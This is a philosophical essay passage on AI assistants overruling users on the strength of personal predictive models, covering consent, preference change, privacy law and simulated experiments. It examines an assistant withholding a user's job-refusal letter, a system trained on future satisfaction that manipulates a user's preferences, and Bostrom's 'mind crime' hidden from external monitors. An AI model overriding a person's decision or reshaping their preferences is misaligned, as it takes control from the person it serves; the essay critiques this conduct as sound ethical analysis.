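The assistant might claim that an informed Ana would have agreed to let it hold the letter. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin explained the problem with this kind of claim in a 1973 essay on John Rawls, who argued that principles of justice are those people would accept if they didn't know their place in society. A hypothetical contract, Dworkin wrote, is "no contract at all". In his example, he doesn't know on Monday what his painting is worth and would sell it for $100. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. Nobody can make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that he would have agreed to on Monday.

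Dworkin, the owner in his example, would have agreed out of ignorance, whereas the assistant's justification relies on what Ana would agree to if she knew more. But a prediction of what someone would agree to with more knowledge still isn't permission. Even if Dworkin would have sold the painting for its full value, the buyer couldn't take it and leave the money on the table. People exercise control over what others may do to them by agreeing, and they haven't exercised it when someone only predicts, however accurately, that they would agree.

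Hypothetical consent can still be a reason to intervene. If Ana would welcome an intervention, it is more likely to be good for her, and when a patient is unconscious, hypothetical consent may be the best guide available. It is a much weaker reason when the person has just refused.

Advance self-binding is different because the person actually agrees. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later plea for release. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a modern case in which Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order a burger.

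The assistant would have a much better reason to refuse Alice than to hold back Ana's letter, because Alice chose the restriction and knew what it would prevent. But she may have changed her mind since, and her instruction gives no way to tell a change of mind from a craving. Ulysses had told his crew exactly when the danger would begin and end, so they didn't have this problem. An instruction is easier to honour fairly if it covers a narrow set of cases and expires, or if the person can cancel it after a short wait.

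If Ana had told her assistant last year to wait two days before sending any letter that turns down a job, that delay would carry out her own decision, but waiting until the offer lapsed would not. If she never gave that instruction, a prediction that she would have given it can't replace it, because the prediction is only another hypothetical agreement.

### When Ana and her model disagree

A model may be very accurate overall and still be wrong in most of the cases where it would overrule the person. Suppose Ana and the model each make the same 1,000 choices between two options, one of which is better for her. Ana picks the better option 90% of the time, the model picks it 85% of the time, and their errors are independent.

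Ana and the model disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. Out of 1,000 choices, the model is right and Ana is wrong in 85 (0.85 × 0.10 × 1,000), while Ana is right and the model is wrong in 135 (0.90 × 0.15 × 1,000). The model is therefore right in only 39% of their 220 disagreements. An assistant that always followed the model would make Ana worse off more often than it helped her, even though the model is right about most choices.

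If the model's accuracy rises to 95%, it is right and Ana wrong in 95 choices, and the reverse is true in 45. The model is then right in 68% of their disagreements. In general, if *a* is Ana's accuracy and *m* is the model's:

share of disagreements in which the model is right = m(1 − a) ÷ [m(1 − a) + a(1 − m)]

Being right in more than half of disagreements may not be enough, because a wrongful intervention can do more harm than a justified one does good. If *p* is the chance that the model is right, *g* the benefit of a justified intervention and *h* the harm of a wrongful one, intervening has a positive expected value only if *pg* is greater than (1 − *p*)*h*, that is, if *p* is greater than *h* ÷ (*h* + *g*). If the harm is three times the benefit, the model must be right in more than 75% of disagreements. For someone as reliable as Ana, that would require an overall accuracy of more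 than about 96.4%.

The same formula supports some interventions. If stopping a fraud would benefit Ana ten times as much as a needless delay would harm her, pausing the payment is worthwhile whenever the chance of fraud is above about 9%. This is one reason a temporary pause is much easier to justify than a lost job offer.

The errors may not be independent, since the model learned from Ana's past choices and could have picked up her mistakes. But shared mistakes don't make a model that is less accurate than Ana more likely to be right when they disagree. When both make the same mistake, they agree, so the case isn't counted as a disagreement. If Ana and the 85% model were both wrong in 50 of the 1,000 choices, instead of the 15 that independence implies, the model would be right in 50 disagreements and Ana in 100, which lowers the model's share to 33%. Whatever the overlap, the model is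 right in most disagreements only if it is more accurate than she is overall.

A defender of the assistant could reply that Ana might be right about nearly everything except late-night purchases, and that the assistant could intervene only there. This is reasonable, but it requires separate evidence of how accurate Ana and the assistant each are on that kind of choice. The assistant might get evidence about late-night purchases by counting how many Ana returned, but it has no earlier cases to count for a decision like moving abroad. The 90% and 85% in the example are invented, since nobody has measured how often a person, or a model of them, is right about what is good for that person.

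Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a similar trade-off mathematically. If a person's orders are imperfect, a robot that infers what the person really prefers and acts on it can always do better than one that follows orders literally. But its performance drops if it is wrong about what the person cares about or how rational they are. Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot could decide when to obey, but should lean towards obedience. The case for overruling Ana is therefore weakest when the model is missing something she cares about, and the model may be unable to distinguish that from Ana making a mistake.

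The calculation also leaves out what Ana loses when the assistant overrules her, even if it is right. If it might withhold any letter, she can no longer rely on her letters being delivered. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* accounts for part of this loss. Its robot would commit in advance to responding in known ways, because people plan better when they know how it will react.

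### "She will thank me later"

The model predicts that Ana would later be glad to have taken the job. Gerald Dworkin's 1972 essay *Paternalism* contains a well-known version of the defence that later approval justifies an intervention. He described a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will come to see that they were wise. A child who hated learning to read may be grateful for it at twenty.

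However, a person's approval is good evidence that an intervention was good only if they would not have approved of a bad one. Suppose an intervention has a 50% chance of being good for someone, and that 90% of people approve after a good one, while 80% approve after a bad one because they adapt to their new lives. Approval then raises the chance that the intervention was good to only about 53%. If only 10% approved after a bad one, it would rise to 90%. Ana might well be in the first situation, as she could be just as glad in ten years to have stayed at home.

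Carroll and colleagues describe an even worse possibility, in which Alice's assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction. It learns to soothe her worries about her health because this is easier than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content, and she approves of what the assistant did, although she would have been horrified by it at the start.

Most methods for training AI systems assume that a person has one fixed set of preferences, represented by a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues instead model a person as moving between "cognitive states", which include beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, and give each state its own reward function. The system's actions can change the person's state as well as the world, and the same action may score well under one of the person's reward functions and badly under another.

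In one simple example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them and rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. If the system shows him the theories every round and adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total is −100 after one round, 0 after two and +100 after three. Over three or more rounds, the highest-scoring plan is therefore to show him the theories.

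We can't conclude from the numbers that the original Bob should count for more, even if it seems obvious. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same mathematical structure, such as one where Bob hates his first piano lesson but loves the later ones. To decide which change is legitimate, we need a moral judgement that the formal description leaves out.

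They compare eight rules for deciding which preferences a system should serve. Each has a cost.

| Preferences that count | Main cost |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards turning the person into someone easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Ignores any earlier objection, so gives even more freedom to influence |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences, or make the later person miserable |
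| Those the person would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping the person improve on that path, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| The person's at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often leaves the system with little it may do |
| The person's now, ignoring the future | Makes the system less capable, and still allows quick manipulation such as clickbait |
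| One set chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still move the person away from it |
| Every set the person could come to have, each of which must rate the system at least as well as doing nothing | May permit only doing nothing |

An example adapted from Derek Parfit shows how serving a person's original wishes can fail, even though it looks like the safest rule for Ana. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His assistant encourages him, and he becomes a poet but hates it. A system that served only his original ambition would keep him writing however much he wanted to stop.

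The assistant's appeal to Ana's later gladness relies on the second rule in the table, which is the least suitable rule for judging an intervention that may itself cause the gladness. The last rule, the most cautious, would forbid holding back the letter because the Ana who wrote it objects. It would allow the assistant to tell her about the prediction only if none of her possible later selves would rather it had kept quiet, a condition that is hard to meet even for harmless advice.

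These drawbacks would remain even if the personal model were perfect, because Carroll and colleagues assume throughout that the system already has full information about every preference the person could have and how each would arise. Better predictions would describe the present Ana and the later one more accurately, but they wouldn't settle which of them the assistant should serve. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having solved the problem.

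### The case for choice engines

Much of the public debate concerns gentler help than Ana's assistant gave her. Sunstein's *Brave New World?* (2024) defends "choice engines", which use information about people to recommend what they should choose. One might rank cars as good, better and best for a particular buyer. Sunstein is chiefly concerned with harm that people do to their future selves, which economists call internalities. Internalities often come from present bias, a tendency to give too little weight to the future. In one study he cites, car buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as worth only 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. Other research he cites finds that buyers consider fuel economy carefully, so the size of the bias is uncertain.

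His best argument is that treating everyone alike helps the wrong people. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks can have less effect on people with poor self-control than on others. In a large sample, the average person would have paid about $1 not to see them. An engine with data on each person could warn only those who would benefit. Calboli and Engelen likewise argue that AI could help nudges serve people's own ends, though they doubt that governments can simply copy methods that have worked for companies.

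Sunstein distinguishes engines by how much they restrict people. In his example of a workplace pension, an engine that only lists suitable plans needn't be paternalistic. A moderately paternalistic one would put obstacles in the way of high-fee plans, such as extra clicks or an "Are you sure?" prompt. A highly paternalistic one would forbid every plan except the one it rated best. By this measure, an assistant that withholds Ana's letter is highly paternalistic.

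He mostly favours engines that leave people free to choose, and he wants legal safeguards against manipulation and self-interested designers. But he also calls freedom of choice "only a presumption", which evidence of large and widespread errors could override. This approach suits fuel costs because buyers broadly agree that saving money is good and an analyst can add up the savings, but nobody can calculate in the same way whether a career is worth more than a circle of friends.

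### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposes a more ambitious version of the idea. It says a superintelligent AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and aim at that. In one example, you want a diamond and choose box A because you think the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky would say that your decision is for box A but your volition is for box B.

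The proposal is attractive because the AI would serve people's own deeper wishes instead of its programmers' opinions, and those wishes could include moral progress that nobody has yet imagined. In Carroll and colleagues' scheme, it belongs with the rules that choose one set of preferences as correct, so it faces the problem of who decides how to extrapolate people's wishes.

Yudkowsky's proposal gives Ana's assistant less support than it might seem to. He was writing about humanity as a whole, and wanted the AI to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. He also thought it should be easier to block an action than to authorise one, and that steering people towards a narrow future should require more agreement than steering them away from a few disasters. Moving Ana to a particular city would be steering her towards a very narrow future. The box example is also unusually simple,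 because the chooser wants only the diamond and would swap boxes as soon as someone told her where it was.

### Learning by choosing

Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, grants that people will need help from AI because modern life presents more decisions than anyone can think through, and those who refuse help may become ineffective. But he argues that nudging, which may be harmless in a pension form, becomes dangerous when the same kind of system shapes nearly every decision.

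Part of his objection is that personalised nudges the user dislikes make sense mainly if someone else controls the assistant. A health agency might put a gruesome warning on a soft drink, but few people would hire an assistant to show them a warning they disliked. As with hypernudges, personalisation also makes the influence hard for the public to criticise.

Koralus's deeper objection is that nudges can limit what people learn. Every nudge relies on some model of how the world works and which actions lead to good results. The more people rely on such a model to make decisions, the less they learn from experience about whether it is right. He gives the example of pensions. When employers guaranteed a retirement income, accepting the default was sensible. After reforms removed many of those guarantees, the same habit became risky, and people who had never had to think about pensions were probably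 less prepared for the change. He adds that people discover some of their values by making decisions, so an assistant that decides for them may also affect what they come to care about.

Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* makes a similar complaint about Sunstein's *Liberal AI* (2026), which maintains that choice engines can respect autonomy and dignity. Steering people towards what they would choose without bias requires first deciding what counts as a bias. Following an engine's advice may also move people's preferences towards its predictions, as in the example of the film service. Cosmos Institute also cites a study by Bastani and colleagues in which school students who practised with ChatGPT scored 48% higher on the practice work but 17% lower on a later exam without it. The study tested mathematics, and people's judgement about their own lives may not decline in the same way. A version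 that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss, so the harm may depend on how a system helps.

Defenders of choice engines can reply that people often prefer not to choose, and that forcing them to choose overrides their wishes, as Sunstein (2017) argues in *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic*. Someone who finds insurance tedious may delegate it and spend the time on decisions she cares about. Some mistakes also do too much harm to justify what they teach. Losing her savings to a fraudster would teach Ana something, but she would be better off learning it from a warning. These replies justify help that people ask for and protection against disaster, but neither applies to Ana's letter. She wanted to make this decision and had spent weeks on it.

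London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, offer a test that does apply to her. They argue that an AI system assists someone only if it helps that person advance the plans and projects that matter to them, while respecting their basic rights. Improving someone's life by some other standard may be unjustified paternalism or domination. They represent a person's freedom as the set of ways of living open to them, given their resources, abilities and society. They also do not measure everything a person values on a single scale, because people may reasonably decline to trade some things away, whatever they are offered in return.

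On this account, information is one of a person's resources. If the assistant tells Ana that the employer allows remote work, she has more ways of living to choose from. If it holds back her letter, the job may stay open a little longer, but she loses the option of turning it down and the life at home she had planned around refusing it.

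## Whose consent is needed to build a personal model and experiment on it?

Someone had to build a model of Ana before her assistant could hold back her letter based on a prediction. She probably accepted terms of service that let the assistant read her mail and personalise its help. But a personal model involves at least four permissions, and she could reasonably give any one of them and refuse the next.

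| Permission | Ana might agree to | And still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Letting the assistant read her mail so it can answer it | Letting it keep ten years of mail to study her |
| Building the model | A model that drafts replies in her style | A model that predicts what she will regret |
| Asking it questions | Which flight she would prefer | When she is too tired to argue |
| Acting on the answers | A reminder | Holding back a letter |

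Daniel Dennett set limits like these on the LLM that researchers fine-tuned on his works. *Persons and their Digital Replicas* (Karpus and Strasser, 2025) reports that he agreed on condition that no third party would get access to the model and that it would not be kept after his death. The team deleted it after he died. Dennett could negotiate because he belonged to the research group, whereas most users of an assistant can only accept its terms or go without it.

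### Why agreeing to collection does not settle the rest

Ana can't weigh the risk of an inference before anyone knows her data will support it. Karpus and Strasser describe an art project, "Made to Measure", in which a Berlin collective obtained five years of a woman's Google searches, but not her name. The artists used the searches to reconstruct her life, filmed an actress re-enacting it, and learned enough to reach her through a personalised message on Instagram. She found the reconstruction strikingly accurate, even about how she had felt at particular times. But she ended her meeting with the actress when she could no longer separate her own memories from the performance. The artists had her consent, but she could hardly have foreseen that effect when she gave it.

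Deleting a person's data after they withdraw consent may not delete the model built from it. If the model consists of a record in an LLM's prompt, deleting the record deletes the model. But if the company fine-tuned an LLM on Ana's messages, it would have to delete the fine-tuned version too. If it had also trained a shared model on thousands of users, removing her contribution could mean retraining that model. Some companies are interested in simulations that continue when the person cannot object. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the Threshold of Personhood, Death, and Grieving* reports that in December 2025 Meta secured a patent on a system that simulates a user's social media activity after death or during a long break. A patent doesn't mean that Meta will build the system.

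Ana's data also describe other people. Her sister wrote half of their correspondence, and a model that predicts how Ana will answer needs some picture of the person she is answering. Personal data can also affect strangers. In *The Predictive Privacy Project*, the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff imagines that 5% of Facebook users state their sexual orientation on their profiles. Facebook could train a model on those users' "likes" and then estimate the orientation of everyone else, including people who chose not to reveal it. The users who state their orientation therefore partly decide whether Facebook can estimate other people's.

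Ana could give separate consent to kinds of question rather than to each question. A model of her might answer thousands of questions a day, and if the assistant asked her about each one, she would soon approve them all without reading. Biobanks, which store tissue for research, often ask donors to agree to a broad range of future studies supervised by a committee. Ana could similarly allow questions about travel and shopping, but require the assistant to ask her before it questioned the model about her health or her weak points in an argument.

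Her sister's position is harder, because if everyone who appears in Ana's messages had a veto, Ana could never have a model of herself. A fairer rule might let the model use her sister's words to interpret Ana's replies but forbid questions about the sister. That would limit the harm, although the sister still wouldn't have consented.

### A special right over models of oneself

Karpus and Strasser ask whether people should have a legally protected right to decide if others may use data about their psychology to build a replica of them. They start from Derek Parfit's view that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness, the persistence of memories, beliefs, desires and character, which comes in degrees. Ana's beliefs and desires partly determine what her model does, so the model may contain a "sliver" of her personhood if connectedness doesn't require consciousness. Even if it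 does, the model can still carry her outlook to other people and shape theirs. Either way, they think she may have stronger grounds for control than ordinary data privacy provides.

Karpus and Strasser accept that a book can also transmit a sliver of its author. But authors have no right to control the readers they influence, so a causal connection to a person's mind can't be enough to give that person a right of control. Karpus and Strasser point to differences between chatbots and books, such as that a chatbot chooses its own words on the person's behalf. But those differences concern misrepresentation, and they would support a right of control even if nothing of the person survived in the model.

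A right based on connectedness is also weakest against inaccurate models, though a person may need more protection from them than from accurate ones. A crude model of Ana has little connection to her, but an insurer that relied on it could treat her worse than an insurer with an accurate model. Treating the model as part of Ana could also work against her, because she might then share responsibility for what it did. Karpus and Strasser find such shared responsibility repugnant when the person never consented to the model, but they leave the question open.

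Young (2026), in *“Hollow Pursuits” and the Right Not to Be Simulated*, bases a similar right on a person's authority over how their identity is used. In his main example, from *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, the engineer Geordi La Forge has the ship's computer simulate an expert, Leah Brahms, from her technical records to help with a repair. The computer adds a personality, La Forge falls for the simulation, and the real Brahms is angry when she discovers it. Her records were legitimately available for engineering, but Young argues that permission to know about a person does not include permission to simulate them.

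Young distinguishes observing people, inferring things about them, and having access to an interactive surrogate for them. The proposed right covers only the surrogate. It fits a conversational model of Ana well, but it's less clear that it would cover software that scores a thousand messages without holding a conversation. Such software may affect her choices more than a chatbot that imitates her.

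A strict right would also restrict things that people value. Everyone imagines how friends would react, and biographers and satirists portray people who would rather they didn't. *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* (Fenwick and Jurcys, 2025) describes LuFlot, a chatbot built on the works of the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Under a strict right, a teacher building a similar chatbot from a critic's published books might have to ask the critic for permission. Young therefore proposes a presumption that can be outweighed by good reasons, including artistic expression, medical training and research. The claim is stronger when the model is persistent, widely shared or commercial, and when its user has power over the person. Ana's assistant meets most of those conditions.

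### Rights over predictions

Other writers would regulate what companies infer about people, whatever kind of model they use. Mühlhoff (2023), in *Predictive privacy*, says that predicting personal information about someone without their knowledge or against their will violates their predictive privacy if it could lead to unequal treatment. The prediction needn't be correct. A statistic about smokers and cancer describes a population, and applying it to one smoker, Alice, is a bet. An insurer that charges Alice more because of that bet has treated her differently whether or not she ever gets cancer.

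This definition seems too broad, because it would cover a bank that froze a payment after predicting, without Ana's knowledge, that a fraudster had made it. Mühlhoff's second definition avoids this by treating predictive privacy as protection for the whole community against the predictive power of large data processors. It aims for democratic control over that power, which could allow fraud detection but forbid insurers from guessing at illnesses. On this view, no individual's consent can resolve the concern, because the power comes from everyone's data. But the second definition gives Ana little help against an assistant that uses her own messages to predict her alone.

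Wachter and Mittelstadt argue in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law lets people control how organisations collect and process their data, but gives them very little control over how organisations evaluate it. They propose a right that would apply to high-risk inferences, such as those that invade privacy or those that are hard to verify but feed into important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, an organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards.

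The prediction that Ana would be glad to have moved abroad would probably fail the reliability requirement, since no published test shows that a personal model can forecast this. But a reliable prediction can be more dangerous. A seller might establish beyond doubt that Ana stops comparing prices after ten at night. Only the acceptability requirements would then protect her, and someone has to decide what is acceptable. Wachter and Mittelstadt also recognise that the right would have to be balanced against trade secrets, free expression and the freedom to run a business. Mühlhoff considers predictive privacy the stronger demand, because even a reasonable inference can violate it.

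### Two experiments on people who had not agreed

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 people. In one group's feeds, the software hid some posts with positive words, and in another's it hid some with negative words. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock reported in 2014 that people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand words they wrote.

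The reaction to the study was much larger than the effect it found. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* identifies two main complaints: participants had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms, and no third party had meaningfully reviewed the study's ethics. The journal responded with an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, which repeated the researchers' statement that their work was consistent with the data policy all users accept. Discover's *Facebook Experiments on Users Faces Blowback* recounts that the journal admitted participants may not have known about the study or had a chance to opt out. Forbes reported that the policy didn't mention research until four months after the experiment.

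*Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* traces the controversy to the unequal relationship between researchers and subjects rather than to the study's effects. This is plausible, because an effect of one word in a thousand can hardly explain the anger. Facebook could change what users saw from their friends, and users had no way to notice. A personal model would increase this inequality, because its holder could also predict how each person would react.

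Researchers at the University of Zurich went further by tailoring messages to individuals. Between November 2024 and March 2025 they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. Some accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. In one condition, an LLM first read a user's posting history and inferred the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The researchers falsely told that LLM that the users had given informed consent.

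The forum's moderators disclosed the experiment in April 2025. The forum banned undisclosed AI content, and the moderators said they would have refused permission. The university said its ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but that this advice was not binding. The researchers argued that the study was important and said they had checked each comment for harm. They later decided not to publish.

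In their draft, tailored AI comments succeeded about 18% of the time and untailored ones about 17%, against roughly 3% for human commenters. The results never passed peer review, and the comparison with humans may not be fair. But if the figures are roughly right, profiling people without their consent barely raised the success rate.

### Would testing on models have been better?

Facebook could have shown the altered feeds to 689,003 personal models instead of to its users. Sparing users a week of manipulated news would have been a real improvement, particularly for anyone who was already depressed. But the company would first have had to build an unwanted model of each user, which would have required far more intimate analysis than hiding a few posts.

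Such a trial would also have been useless for measuring the effect, because personal models are poor at predicting how a message changes people. Their errors would be far larger than a difference of one word in a thousand. Facebook would have had to confirm the result on real users, who would still have needed to consent. If a company skips that step and applies the winning version to everyone, it runs the first real test on its customers without calling it an experiment.

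Young considers a limiting case without these complications. Somebody builds a faithful simulation of another person, interacts with it once in private and deletes it, and the person never finds out. Young accepts that the person has suffered no substantial harm, but thinks there may still be a weak wrong, because the user was not entitled to turn the person's identity into something that responds. Young then has to explain why this is worse than imagining the same conversation in detail, and answers that the simulation exists outside the user's mind. But so does a novelist's private draft, and few people think a novelist wrongs a neighbour by writing a scene about them and burning it. The draft doesn't respond, but it's hard to see why that should matter so much if nobody else ever sees the result.

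The case for requiring consent is much stronger for Ana's assistant than for that private user. The assistant keeps a model of her, runs thousands of trials on it and then uses the results to choose how to act toward her, so she has a direct interest in those trials. It could reasonably test, without asking her, whether an explanation of her tax form was clear. But it would still need her consent to search for the message most likely to overcome her objections, even if it ran the search on a model.

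Trials run on models of people instead of the people themselves may also fall outside ethical review. Under US federal research rules, a living person is a human subject if a researcher "generates" identifiable private information about them, even without contact. Inferring someone's illnesses from private messages could qualify, while studying public posts often would not. But the rules mainly apply to federally funded research, and a private company that experiments on models of its customers usually has no ethics board that must approve the work.

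### What the law covers in late 2026

Sebastian Porsdam Mann told ScienceNews, in an interview published as *Digital doppelgängers may extend lifespan*, that people should always get consent before making a personalised language model, but that the law does not stop them from making one without it. His legal claim is too strong for a company in the European Union. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, including predictions of their preferences or behaviour, and this describes a personal model almost exactly.

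A company therefore needs a lawful basis for building one. Consent is one such basis, and it must be specific, informed and as easy to withdraw as to give. A recital to the GDPR says people should be able to consent separately to different operations where appropriate, which supports the division into four permissions. But a company may sometimes rely on its "legitimate interests" instead, unless the person's interests outweigh them. People can object to this, and the company must then stop any profiling for direct marketing.

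Anonymised data fall outside the GDPR, and Mühlhoff warns that companies can use such data to train models that predict things about other people. This gap matters less for a model of one named person. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that a model designed to provide information about the individuals in its training data can't count as anonymous. Its example was a model fine-tuned to mimic someone's voice.

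Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions including explicit consent, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Holding back a letter that refuses a job might well have such an effect, while reordering Ana's reading list usually would not. Mühlhoff adds that a company can avoid the article's restrictions by having a person approve each decision.

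Wachter and Mittelstadt called inferences "economy class" data because the GDPR's rights of access, correction and deletion were weaker for them. The EU's Court of Justice has since closed part of the gap. In 2022 it ruled that data from which someone could infer a person's sexual orientation deserve the same protection as data that state it. In 2023 it held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. In 2025 it held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision used their data. None of these rulings gives Ana a general right to have a forecast about her justified in advance, and she would find it hard to prove that a prediction about a life she never led is inaccurate.

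The GDPR also doesn't apply to purely personal activities, so it probably doesn't cover Young's private simulation. It doesn't protect the dead either. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the rules. Information would count as personal only for an organisation that could reasonably identify the person. The proposal would also make it clearer that developers can rely on legitimate interests to train and run AI systems, as long as people have an unconditional right to object.

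Article 5 of the EU AI Act, in force for this purpose since February 2025, bans some manipulation outright. Four conditions must hold:

1. The AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These aim to distort a person's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
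4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

A separate ban covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again only if significant harm is likely. If Ana's assistant secretly steered her into a move, it might break the law if the move ruined her, but would probably be legal if she thrived. Article 5 doesn't cover simulated experiments that never affect anyone's behaviour. It also doesn't cover exploiting a weakness peculiar to one person, such as agreeing to things late at night, unless the techniques themselves are manipulative or deceptive. Nor would it cover the assistant openly refusing to send Ana's letter, because that would override her decision without distorting it.

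US state laws on digital replicas mostly protect faces and voices. Tennessee's ELVIS Act (2024) covers a person's name, photograph, voice and likeness. Illinois defines a digital replica as a realistic performance in a sound recording or audiovisual work, and California's definition requires a recognisable voice or visual likeness. A text model that predicts whether someone will take a job has no voice or visual likeness. One California rule could still be a good pattern for consent to personal models. It makes a contract for a performer's digital replica unenforceable if the replica would replace work the performer could have done in person, the contract's description of the intended uses isn't reasonably specific, and the performer had no lawyer or union to negotiate it.

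California's privacy law is more relevant to prediction because, as Mühlhoff notes, it explicitly counts inferences about a consumer's preferences, attitudes and behaviour as personal information. The state's attorney general advised in 2022 that consumers can ask to see inferences a company has generated internally. But the right to deletion covers information that a business collected "from the consumer", which arguably excludes inferences the business made itself. Ana might therefore be able to see what the model predicts about her but not have the prediction deleted.

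In *A Private Law Framework for Personal AI Replicas*, Jurcys, Kozuka and Fenwick (2026) call for legal rules and technical design that together make personal data private by default, as an alternative to this "reactive doctrinal patchwork". That would help with models built by companies that Ana knowingly deals with, but less with predictions that strangers can make from other people's data.

### A proposed international consensus

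Some of the people who disagree about particular uses have tried to agree on general principles. In *Beyond Deepfakes*, Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2025) developed a framework through a meeting of experts in Singapore in September 2025. The preprint's title described the framework as "an International Ethical Consensus", while the title of the version published in July 2026 describes it only as a step "towards" one. The later title is accurate, because the article has 23 authors, several of whom have proposed or defended personal models, and no public body has adopted the framework.

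Hurshman and colleagues treat a digital duplicate as a tool for a specific context, so a model suited to a museum may be unacceptable in a hospital. The first tier of their framework covers harm and proportionality, and the second covers four supporting values: permission to use the information, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access. How much each value matters depends on the context.

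This flexibility is useful because a memorial chatbot and a treatment predictor raise different risks. It also means that other considerations can sometimes outweigh the need for permission. On Young's view, a model made without authorisation infringes a claim even if it does no harm, though other reasons may outweigh that claim. On a harm-based view, a harmless model may need much less justification. The difference matters for a custodial AI, which could always say that its trials harmed nobody and were for Ana's welfare. A proportionality requirement partly addresses this, since the assistant would have to show that the benefit justified the intrusion. The Zurich researchers' profiling would have had difficulty passing that test, because its gain was about one percentage point.

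### Could experiments wrong the model itself?

A simulated experiment could harm not only Ana and the people around her but also the simulation itself, if it were conscious. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that an AI system might simulate human minds in enough detail to make them conscious. To study psychology, it could create trillions of these simulations, expose them to various stimuli, and destroy them once they yielded no more useful information. Bostrom calls this "mind crime". Because it would happen entirely inside the computer, people monitoring only the system's effects on the outside world could miss it.

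Yudkowsky had raised the same danger in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008). If an AI system tries to predict people well, its most accurate model of a person might itself be a person, which the system might then discard for a better model. He suggested a test that may wrongly flag a harmless program as a possible person but must never clear a program that is one. An AI system could then run whatever the test cleared, and nobody would need a complete theory of consciousness first. A simulation of a bouncing ball should pass easily, but it is hard to find a test that also clears models good enough to be useful.

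Simulated experiments can spare people from harmful trials only if the models respond as people would. But if responding like a person is evidence of having experiences, the models best able to replace human subjects would also have the strongest claim not to be experimented on.

But fidelity, in the sense of matching someone's answers, is very weak evidence of experience. A spreadsheet of Ana's answers from two weeks ago would match her answers today exactly as often as she matches herself. Its normalised accuracy would be 1, but nobody thinks a spreadsheet can suffer. The spreadsheet would fail on new questions, but in 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a given length. No one could build this machine, but it would talk like a person while only looking up stored replies.

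Adding an interview with Ana to the prompt can make an LLM's predictions about her more accurate, but it doesn't change the LLM itself. If the LLM has experiences at all, there's no obvious reason why it would have more of them when it predicts her answers correctly. A distressing trial on a bad model of Ana could matter just as much as the same trial on a good one.

A model's convincing description of its pain is also weak evidence that it has experiences if a model without them would produce such a description almost as often. Approval from someone who would have approved anyway is weak evidence for the same reason. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance that the model has experiences, and that it would describe pain convincingly 95% of the time if it did and 90% of the time if it did not. A convincing description would then raise the chance only to about 1.05%. The evidence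 gets weaker as the ratio between 95 and 90 gets closer to 1, and training on human writing about pain pushes it in that direction.

People can reasonably infer one another's feelings from behaviour because they already know that other people have similar brains and bodies, which an LLM lacks. A model's fidelity to Ana would therefore be stronger evidence of feelings if the model achieved it by copying the processes in her brain. Anders Sandberg, who has written on the ethics of brain emulation, recommends assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treating it accordingly. The dilemma would be serious for such a model. Karpus and Strasser call replicas without experience "zombie" replicas, and concede that the most advanced ones may be hard to tell from replicas that do have experience.

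A future LLM might conceivably predict a person so well that its internal processes resembled the person's in the ways that matter. Philosophers disagree about which ways those are, and some think that no digital computer could be conscious. Researchers would have to examine how the model works, because its score on a fidelity test could not settle the question. Until they know more, an assistant could exercise some caution with little effort. For example, if it wants to find out whether Ana prefers to hear bad news by phone or in a message, it can ask her instead of simulating a death in her family a thousand times.

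## Can personal models be designed to protect autonomy?

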